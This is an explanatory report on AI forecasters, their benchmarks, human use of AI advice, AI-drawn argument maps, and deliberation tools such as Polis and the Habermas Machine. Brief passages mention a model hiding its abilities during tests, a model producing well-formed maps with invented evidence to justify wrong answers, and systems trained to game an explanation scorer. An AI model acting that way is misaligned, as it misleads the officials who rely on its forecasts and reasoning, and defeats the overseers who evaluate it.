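Most AI forecasters are general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold that takes them through a research routine. Suppose the official asks one whether parliament will pass an AI safety bill by 31 December. With invented numbers, the system might work like this:

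1. It splits the question. To pass in time, the bill has to leave committee, get a vote before the winter recess and win that vote.
2. It searches news sites and the parliamentary calendar, and discards articles that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. It looks for a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Of 40 comparable bills that reached this stage, 10 passed in time, or 25%.
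4. It drafts several forecasts. One run estimates an 80% chance of leaving committee, then 50% of getting a vote in time, then 80% of winning it, which multiply to 32%. Four other runs give 22%, 25%, 30% and 45%.
5. It combines them. The median is 30%, but a supervising model notices that the 45% run relied on an article from before parliament postponed the vote. Correcting that run to 28% brings the median down to 28%.
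6. It adjusts for a known bias. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so the system makes the forecast more extreme by raising its odds to a power, here 1.5. The odds of 0.28/0.72 become about 0.24, which is a probability of roughly 20%.

Real systems use different versions of this routine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the start-up Cassi that writes sub-questions and search queries, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final forecast. The supervisor and the correction for hedging come from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, as described in Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. Builders also try to copy the habits of accurate human forecasters, such as looking for contrary evidence,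 but *Programming Prescience* (2026) found that their success varies.

The correction for hedging needs regular checking. If a newer model doesn't hedge and correctly forecasts 20%, the same correction would lower that to 11%.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch whether a new philanthropic project would halve the rate of respiratory infections in the US by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it estimated a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. The main reason it gave was that several unlikely things all had to happen: scientists would have to beat more than 200 viruses, regulators would have to approve the products in time, and people would have to keep using them against a mild illness. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but two AI systems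 can easily share a mistake, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet. As Epoch AI points out, a model therefore can't have seen the answers in its training data. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict.

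*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI systems. By July 2026, the institute no longer found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and several AI systems. For Cassi, the leading system, the p-value was 0.41, so if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. Cassi also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

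In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains ForecastBench's index, on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, still far from perfect, and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't, for a Brier score of about 0.097.

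Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison includes no human forecasts made after 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but FRI concedes in its own announcement that it last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024. FRI adjusts statistically for the difficulty of newer questions and admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. FRI also accepts that the questions generated from data may favour AI, because they reward looking up figures and calculating base rates.

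The market questions have a different problem because forecasters receive the current market price and could copy it without knowing anything else. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 500 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 25 false winners. Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. Their near tie on these questions may therefore reflect how well both use a good price more than how well they would predict without one.

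Bridgewater's results suggest using AI forecasts alongside market prices where a market exists. Its technical report, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), found that the system was less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded markets. But according to Flahavan, combining its forecasts with the latest price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecasts contained information that the price didn't reflect.

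### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* compares AI with people forecasting at the same time, unlike ForecastBench, which uses an old human baseline. Ten professional forecasters with strong records, known as Pros, answered 99 of the questions in a larger tournament for bots. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were chosen. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' answers.

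For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score depends on the probabilities that each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the Pros gave the outcome that occurred 80% and the bots gave it 60%, the bots score −28.8. A score of 0 is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) has the latest figures.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
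|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did (for example, 49% instead of 60%). By summer 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in the spring.

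The choice of bots made a large difference. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.1, about as far behind the Pros as the best bots had been in 2024. A ministry that buys an AI forecaster without checking its record may not get a good one.

Bots' rankings have also improved in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. The best bot in one 2025 cup came 25th, and a system from the start-up Mantic was eighth among 549 contestants in the next, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). A year later, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the 20 August standings reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites The Economist's coverage of the Cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters.

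De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, considers the Cup closer to an exhibition than a strict test. But he has changed his mind since 2025, when he thought the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks human judgment matters less than he had believed, because people often use it as a substitute for research they have no time to do. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

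### Whether people forecast better with AI help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI assistant makes people better forecasters. In November 2023 they asked online participants to predict six numbers for the end of December, such as the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. Their analysis covered 991 people, each randomly assigned one of three chatbots. One was GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and another was the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

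The table shows errors in standardised units, where lower is better. The median columns use each group's middle forecast, a simple way to combine its members' views.

| Assistant | Average person's error | Same, without the bitcoin question | Median forecast's error | Same, without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
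| Deliberately flawed instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant cut the average error by 24% and the flawed one by 28%, but the difference was not significant. This is odd, because the flawed assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked it directly about migrant arrivals, its answer was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

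Much of the oddity comes from one question about the bitcoin network's computing power. Many participants seem to have confused this with bitcoin's price, and the flawed assistant happened to steer people towards much larger numbers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. The researchers hadn't planned to exclude the question, but their reason for doing so is convincing.

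The flawed assistant still helped the average person, perhaps because discussing numbers made people think harder. It may also have kept them from making wild guesses. The median forecasts fit this second explanation, because wild guesses hardly affect a median, while a mistake that everyone shares shifts it. With the bitcoin question excluded, the flawed assistant nearly doubled the median forecast's error, from 0.15 to 0.28. If a ministry gave all its analysts the same poor assistant, most of them might improve while their combined forecast got worse.

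The control group also had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how people would have done without AI. It also didn't test whether people improved on the predictions the good assistant would have made alone, which matters more now that the best systems forecast about as well as top professionals. Schoenegger and colleagues raised this question by comparing forecasting with chess, where people could improve on a computer's play for about ten years, until computers became much stronger.

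A newer experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), measured how far people move towards advice. Participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then gave a final answer. If w is the weight they put on the advice,

final forecast = (1 − w) × initial forecast + w × advice

Participants gave an average weight of 0.65 to an AI presented as the company's, and 0.55 each to a personal AI and a human expert, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Someone who began at 40 and saw the company AI recommend 60 would typically finish at 53. Final forecasts were more accurate on average. When participants saw both AIs, they gave them a combined weight of 0.65, no more than the company's AI received alone. That seems sensible, because different models often make the same mistakes.

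The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither is biased, it is

w = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If a person's forecasts are typically off by 20 points and an AI's by 10, the most accurate weighted average of the two gives the AI a weight of 0.8. If the AI's error falls to 5 points, its best weight rises to 0.94. An office that cares only about accuracy therefore has reason to defer more as AI improves, until its staff contribute almost nothing to the forecast.

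Some evidence suggests that the benefit of AI help depends on who receives it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small trial on Polymarket in which the benefit varied with a particular, measurable kind of human ability. Schoenegger and colleagues had earlier found no difference in benefit between stronger and weaker forecasters, but they judged skill from a handful of short questions. Neither result is firm enough for a ministry to use in deciding which of its staff should work with an AI forecaster.

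### Whether institutions decide better

Evidence that AI forecasts improve decisions is much harder to find than evidence of their accuracy. At the Czech National Bank, a machine-learning model predicted quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). The model is useful if it is faster or cheaper, but this result doesn't show that the bank set better interest rates. RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, also has reason to want faster forecasts. A director of its forecasting initiative said that human forecasters would need months to make even initial forecasts on all the questions the initiative follows.

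The clearest cases of AI forecasts improving decisions come from trading. One start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, though Alexander noted this could be luck. But forecasts settle trading decisions more directly than policy decisions. A trader who thinks an event has a 30% chance can buy when it is priced at 20%, while an official who learns that a safety bill has a 20% chance of passing still has to consider what she wants, what she can do about it and how others will respond.

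De Neufville thinks this is now the main difficulty. Decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and they can't learn either from a single probability. He expects AI to help because it can answer follow-up questions that would take a human team too long. This is reasonable but hasn't yet been shown. A ministry could begin to test it by recording, before it sees each forecast, what it plans to do and what probability would change that plan, then counting how often the forecasts cross that threshold.

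### The questions that matter most for AI policy

An official considering licences for advanced AI models needs conditional forecasts, which would let her compare the chance of a serious AI incident with and without licensing. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested this about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026, and FRI was preparing a better measurement.

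Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the person using it. Suppose conditions over the next few years are equally likely to be alarming or calm, and parliament is more likely to pass a licensing law if they are alarming.

| | Alarming conditions | Calm conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of an incident without the law | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of an incident with the law | 30% | 7.5% |

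In this example, the law cuts the risk by a quarter under any conditions. But if it passes, conditions are probably alarming, so the risk given that it passes is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 7.5%, or 25.5%. If it fails, conditions are probably calm, and the risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%. A perfect forecaster would report a higher risk with the law than without it, and the official might conclude that the law causes incidents. She needs the causal comparison, which holds conditions fixed. Averaged over both kinds of conditions, the risk is 18.75% if parliament imposes the law and 25% if it doesn't.

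An AI forecaster can approximate this by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for software. The method still fails if it leaves out an important factor, and nobody can rerun history to check. FRI is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Alexander expects the results to show at least roughly how much less accurate AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones, though governments are much more complicated than the game.

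Questions about AI itself have been unusually hard for forecasters. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since 5% events do happen, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasts underestimated AI progress throughout an 18-month period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better.

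Forecasters can also overestimate the effects of AI, so adjusting every forecast upward would not fix the problem. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists to predict the results of a trial of novices doing laboratory biology. Language models helped the novices less than most of the forecasters had expected. Someone can underestimate what models can do and still overestimate how much they help a beginner in the laboratory, and a biosecurity official needs to avoid both mistakes.

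Long-range questions are hard to score. The questions in Metaculus' spring contest resolved within about five months, and a good record on them may be weak evidence of accuracy on questions about 2040. Researchers can instead test a system on past questions, as Finnveden proposed for models trained only on old data. However, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, questions claims of parity with superforecasters that depend on such tests, because information about the outcome often leaks into the system's research. For instance, a search for what people knew in 2015 can return a page edited in 2020.

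### Who built the forecasters

Businesses make most of the leading AI forecasters. Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind supplied the top systems on ForecastBench, Bridgewater built its own forecaster, and FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell forecasts. However, hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in Metaculus' spring contest.

Much of an AI forecaster's skill comes from the general model it runs on. In the same contest, Metaculus ran a simple bot on GPT-5.1 with a news search and a prompt of about 30 lines. It came 18th of 173, although the best builders were using newer models. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems. By that estimate, a charity that paid for a forecaster as good as the best start-up's would have given users that level of skill about six months early at most, and would have gained them nothing if they could already buy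 the start-up's product.

This counts strongly against the claim that accurate AI forecasters needed philanthropy, though the businesses had some philanthropic help. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, presented an early bot built on GPT-4o, and the center hoped that AI companies would soon add such tools to their own models. Coefficient Giving supported *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper linked to FutureSearch. A nonprofit also runs ForecastBench, which gives the start-ups a public ranking to compete on.

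Donors may still make the most difference by funding public tests. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts, so creating the product doesn't require a grant. Customers need to know whether those forecasts are good, but a company has little reason to pay for a public test that might embarrass it. FRI's work with Freeciv could show whether each company's forecasts are good.

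### Reasons that people cannot check

An official who receives a forecast will probably read the explanation before deciding whether to trust it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well explanations indicate accuracy, using more than 55,000 forecasts with written reasons from a US intelligence-funded tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Human ratings of an explanation had a correlation of only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy. Raters seemed mostly to reward length, which had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings and almost none with accuracy.

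A language model did better than human readers of single forecasts when it scored the explanations for 60 features, such as using past statistics or oversimplifying the problem. Its combined score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts. This advantage disappeared in a second dataset, where people had rated how helpful the explanations were. The scores also identified poor forecasters better than they identified the best ones, so they are more useful for rejecting a forecast than for trusting one.

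People wrote those explanations, and the method may work less well on explanations written by a machine. Metaculus prompts its bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. A person who does all this shows some discipline, but the bots do it every time, even when their forecasts are poor. Developers could also train a system to produce whatever features the scorer rewards.

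The routine that makes forecasts accurate also makes them hard to explain. In the safety bill example, the final 20% came from taking the median of five runs and applying a statistical correction, so no single chain of reasoning produced it. A fluent explanation written at the end would partly summarize arguments that had pointed to different numbers.

Written reasons are still useful if the official can check parts of them. She may not be able to judge a forecast of 20%, but she can ask the committee clerk about the timetable. If she learns that a vote before the recess has only a 20% chance, putting that figure into the run that gave 32% lowers its forecast to about 13% (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8). She can also give the system the new information and see whether its forecast falls. This is a simple version of the explanation tests that Coefficient Giving wanted to fund.

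Asking Claude about Anthropic's risk report creates a conflict of interest, and the same problem can arise with forecasts, since xAI and Google DeepMind have systems near the top of ForecastBench. Harford is uneasy about some of the world's most powerful companies controlling influential forecasts, because predictions can change the events they describe.

Harford also worries about losing the benefits of making a forecast, which the people Founders Pledge interviewed had valued more than the number itself. He adds another benefit, citing research by Tetlock and colleagues which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An office could keep some of these benefits by having staff write down their own probabilities before they see the AI's, as participants in the advice experiment did. After a year, it could score both sets of forecasts to find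 out on which questions its staff still have information that the AI's forecasts don't reflect.

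## Argument maps and machine-assisted deliberation

Even with a perfect forecast of how licensing would affect the risk of an AI accident, the official deciding whether to introduce it would still have to weigh the arguments on each side and find out what the people affected could accept. Argument maps are meant to help with the first task and online deliberation with the second.

### Building an argument map

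An argument map is usually a set of boxes joined by lines, with one claim in each box. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe the conventions they taught students. Students group claims as one reason if they support a conclusion only in combination, and as separate reasons if each supports it independently. They group objections the same way. A dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the text never states.

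Suppose the official has a minister's speech, an industry letter and a newspaper column about licensing. Her map might look like this:

- Claim: The government should license the training of the most capable AI models.
  - Reason 1, which needs both parts: (a) some of these models could cause a catastrophe, and (b) inspectors could identify the dangerous ones in time.
    - Objection to 1(b): A model can hide its abilities during tests.
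  - Reason 2: Licensing would tell the government who is training such models.
  - Objection: Only large companies could afford to comply.
    - Reply: The law would exempt smaller projects.

The minister never stated 1(b), but his argument fails without it, so she adds it with a dashed border. Finding such gaps is much of the value of making a map by hand.

A language model can do the same job in four steps:

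1. It extracts the claims. The columnist's sentence "Licences would protect the giants and wouldn't even make us safer" contains two.
2. It merges duplicates. "Only giants could afford a licence" and "start-ups would drown in paperwork" become one objection.
3. It labels each link as support or attack, and works out which claims depend on each other.
4. It attaches to each box the passage that the claim came from.

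A mistake at any step can still produce a tidy map. If the model draws 1(a) and 1(b) as separate reasons when the argument needs both, the case for licensing looks much stronger than it is. A reader who gives each part an independent 70% chance of being true should put the chance that both are true at 49%. From the faulty map, she may think the argument needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one is true is 91%.

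The model might also attach the objection about hidden abilities to the main claim instead of 1(b). It would then look like one more general worry about licensing, and the reader might not notice that it undermines all of Reason 1. In the merging step, the model could combine "licensing would slow start-ups" with "licensing would slow AI development", which some supporters of licensing consider an advantage. The reader can catch a misused source by opening the passage, but she has to read the texts herself to find an objection the model left out.

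In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked the maps that GPT-5.4 drew to explain its answers to logic and picture puzzles. Two coders found structural faults in only 5 of 180 maps. But for 60 of the maps, the researchers had asked the model to justify a wrong answer, and it generally complied with a well-formed diagram. Of those 60, 43% contained false or invented evidence, 50% drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, and 17% left out a crucial constraint. These errors were almost absent from maps of correct answers, so checking for them could help a careful reader spot a wrong answer.

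### What the classroom studies measured

The older evidence for argument mapping comes from courses in which students made the maps themselves. Tim van Gelder, who helped develop the best-known version of the method, pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations, and 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

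Van Gelder estimated that students gain about 0.11 from a semester at college even without a mapping course, which leaves roughly 0.6 for the course itself. One meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.34 for college-level critical-thinking courses of all kinds. A later one, summarised by Clearing House Unterricht (2023), covered schoolchildren as well as adults and found 0.30. So mapping courses appear to do about twice as well as others. But the studies compared used different students and tests, and van Gelder said nobody had yet run a large randomised trial.

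Over several years, Cullen and colleagues compared 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week argument-mapping seminar with a control group of 56 others, many of whom had wanted a place. Both groups took the logical reasoning section of the US law school admission test before and after. Seminar students improved by an average of 2.6 questions, and the control group by 0.5. Dividing the difference of 2.1 questions by a standard deviation of about 3 gives the reported effect size of 0.71. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also gave higher marks to the seminar students' essays.

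This is a strong result for a skill that is hard to teach, but it may not be due to the maps. The seminar students spent over five hours a week on problem sets and got detailed feedback from instructors, while the control group had no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the intensive teaching. They also point out that most earlier studies used a critical-thinking test with known flaws, and that in other recent work the effect of mapping was three times as large on that test as on the law school test.

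The rest of the literature is thin. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education, of which 26 had fewer than 50 participants and 34 were quasi-experiments. The outcome measures ranged from standard tests to course grades. A review chapter, *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, likewise reports that the largest gains have come mainly from computer-assisted mapping courses. It adds that, according to two meta-analyses, the best method may instead be to have a specially trained instructor teach critical thinking within an ordinary subject, using discussion and a problem to solve.

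In a 2006 blog post, *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, Van Gelder attributed disappointing results to outsiders who kept testing the method without its most important ingredient, a great deal of practice. If he is right, the classroom studies give little support to AI that draws the map for its user, because it removes the practice, and more support to AI that comments on maps people have drawn. Van Gelder thought the shortage of instructors who could give good feedback was a key obstacle to wider use, and he wanted software to provide that feedback.

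### A test of maps built by AI

Wang and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI's reasoning better when they see it as a map. They gave 204 online participants 15 puzzles each. Participants answered, saw the model's reasoning either as a map or as organised text with the same content, and could then change their answer. For five of the puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

On hard verbal puzzles, people with maps followed the faulty reasoning 20 percentage points less often than people with text, and switched to the right answer 18 points more often. On easy verbal puzzles, the format made no reliable difference. On picture puzzles, people with maps overrode faulty reasoning to reach the right answer 23 points less often than people with text. Wang and colleagues think maps did worse on these puzzles because boxes of words gave people no way to check claims about shapes.

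People were less satisfied with maps on the verbal puzzles, where maps helped, and more satisfied with them on the picture puzzles, where they didn't. A company that chose the format by customer ratings would therefore choose wrongly for both. This is better evidence that the market will neglect a reasoning tool than a general complaint about commercial incentives, though it comes from one experiment.

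The result is encouraging for the official, because a policy dispute is also verbal and hard. But each puzzle had one right answer that could be deduced from the information given. Nobody can deduce whether licensing is a good idea, and the map of a public dispute may contain dozens of claims that depend on outside evidence. The benefit on verbal puzzles also seemed concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment didn't test whether anyone reasoned better afterwards without the map.

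Work on automatic mapping also somewhat supports the capabilities objection. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes an engine that reconstructs the arguments in a text. Training models on the engine's output improved their performance on other critical-thinking tasks. A public library of argument maps funded by a charity might therefore also serve as training data.

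### How Polis groups voters

An argument map shows how arguments fit together but not who accepts them. Polis, an online platform first coded in 2012, collects that information. Participants see short statements one at a time, vote to agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements. They can't reply to one another, which leaves little room for the quarrels common in online debate.

The software treats each person's votes as a point in space and flattens the space to the two dimensions along which people differ most. It then uses k-means clustering to group nearby points. Suppose eight people vote on three statements about AI.

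| Voter | The government should license the most capable models | Companies should publish their safety tests | Licences would mainly protect big companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| 2 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| 3 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| 4 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 5 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 6 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 7 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
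| 8 | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

Voters 1–5 differ from one another on at most one statement, as do voters 6–8, but each voter in the first set differs from each voter in the second on at least two. The software would therefore report two groups, A (voters 1–5) and B (voters 6–8).

To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the estimate as

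(agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The added numbers put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep it moderate when few have.

| Statement | Total agreeing | Group A | Group B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License the most capable models | 5 of 8 | 6/7 | 1/5 | 0.17 |
| Publish safety tests | 5 of 8 | 4/7 | 3/5 | 0.34 |
| Licences protect big companies | 3 of 8 | 1/7 | 4/5 | 0.11 |

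Licensing and publication each have five supporters, so an ordinary poll would show a tie. Publication scores twice as high as licensing because it has a majority in both groups. This scoring method is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree.

A statement can get the top score without nearly everyone agreeing with it. Taiwan's government, the best-known user of Polis, applied a stricter test. In an interview on SayIt, an archive of transcripts, the speaker explains that with two groups, a statement needed as many supporters as there were people in the larger group plus half of the smaller one. In the example, that would be 81% of voters, but only 62.5% support publication.

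### How much depends on the software and the organiser

The scores depend on how Polis groups voters. If it split group A into voters 1–3 and voters 4–5, the score for publication would fall to 4/5 × 1/4 × 3/5, or 0.12. Licensing would score 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/5, also 0.12. Publication would no longer be the statement with the broadest support, even though nobody had changed a vote. Polis wouldn't report three groups with only eight voters, but it can report up to five groups in larger conversations.

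*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with a median of 332 participants and found that the number of groups often depends on how it is calculated. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct. Polis also almost always reports at least two groups, even if opinion isn't really divided, so an official who announces that the public falls into two camps may be reporting a feature of the software.

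The small table also does not show the problem of missing votes. In conversations where the organiser lets in many new statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. The software chooses which statements people see, and its intended formula favours those others have already agreed with. Other things being equal, the chance of showing a statement depends on the square of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). After ten votes, a statement everyone supported would be 121 times as likely to appear as one everyone opposed. A bug switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026.

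Organisers also have a lot of influence. They had written a median of 23 statements before voting opened, and afterwards they could reject statements that participants proposed. Of about 21,000 statements with at least ten votes, 82% drew more agreement than disagreement, so an official can't infer much from broad agreement with a statement about AI safety.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find common ground in statements that somebody has already written. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system, the Habermas Machine, to write such statements. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested the system on UK residents, mostly in groups of about five, with questions such as whether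 to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A language model, a specially trained version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and shows the group the leading drafts.
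5. Participants rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group ranks these too.

The team's follow-up paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues' *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), gives examples of the number of drafts (32) and of a way to combine the rankings (the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs). Suppose five people rank three drafts, which would lower the voting age now, lower it for local elections first, or keep it at 18. Two people prefer them in that order, two in the reverse order, and one puts the local-elections draft first. That draft has the fewest first choices, but it wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two.

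The choice of rule is a value judgment. An earlier version of the system scored drafts by how much each person would like them, and could choose the draft with either the highest total score or the highest minimum score. Suppose five people would rate one draft 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and would all rate another draft 5. The first rule picks the first draft, because its total is 29 rather than 25. The second rule picks the second draft, because its lowest score is 5 rather than 1.

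The experiments had 5,734 participants in total, of whom 439, in 75 groups, took part in the comparison with human mediators. One member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Groups preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

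To study changes of opinion, the researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split 80–20 scored 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points after people used the machine, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. People preferred revised statements to first drafts about two-thirds of the time, and the revisions gave minority views slightly more weight than their share of the group (36% against 29%).

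The team then ran an online assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Participants heard no expert testimony, and the machine can't check facts. Tessler and colleagues accept that the machine may produce an ill-informed statement if participants give it ill-informed opinions.

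In 2026, the team still listed empirical, technical and theoretical work to do before AI mediation could deliver on its promise. Recruitment may be one obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, describes a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An AI-assisted debate about AI may therefore underrepresent sceptics.

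*Habermolt* (2026) raises a different complaint, that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but they would lose the practice in judging that some value deliberation for.

### Whether agreement shows better reasoning

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's results have two possible explanations. Participants may have considered one another's reasons and come to share an understanding of the issue, or the machine may have found wording that everyone could accept, which creates the appearance of common ground. Rankings of statements can't show which explanation is correct.

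He recommends a measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "inspectors could identify dangerous models", and rank some policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two similarities)

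Two people who disagree about the considerations (−0.5) and, to about the same extent, about the policies (−0.4) have a gap of 0.1 and score 0.8. Two others who rank the policies almost identically (0.9) but for largely unrelated reasons (0.1) have a gap of 0.8 and score −0.6. The first pair knows what the dispute is about, while the second pair would sign the same statement but might disagree once the government had to decide the details.

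Flechtner used the index to test AI models deliberating with one another. His evidence comes from 1,980 runs, 1,320 of which included a discussion. The runs used groups of five AI agents and covered 12 topics that human citizens' assemblies had considered. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about a year old by late 2026. The table gives results for agents with explicit instructions on how to deliberate well, and its first row also includes agents with only a basic prompt.

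| Measure | People | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, such as respect and justification (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
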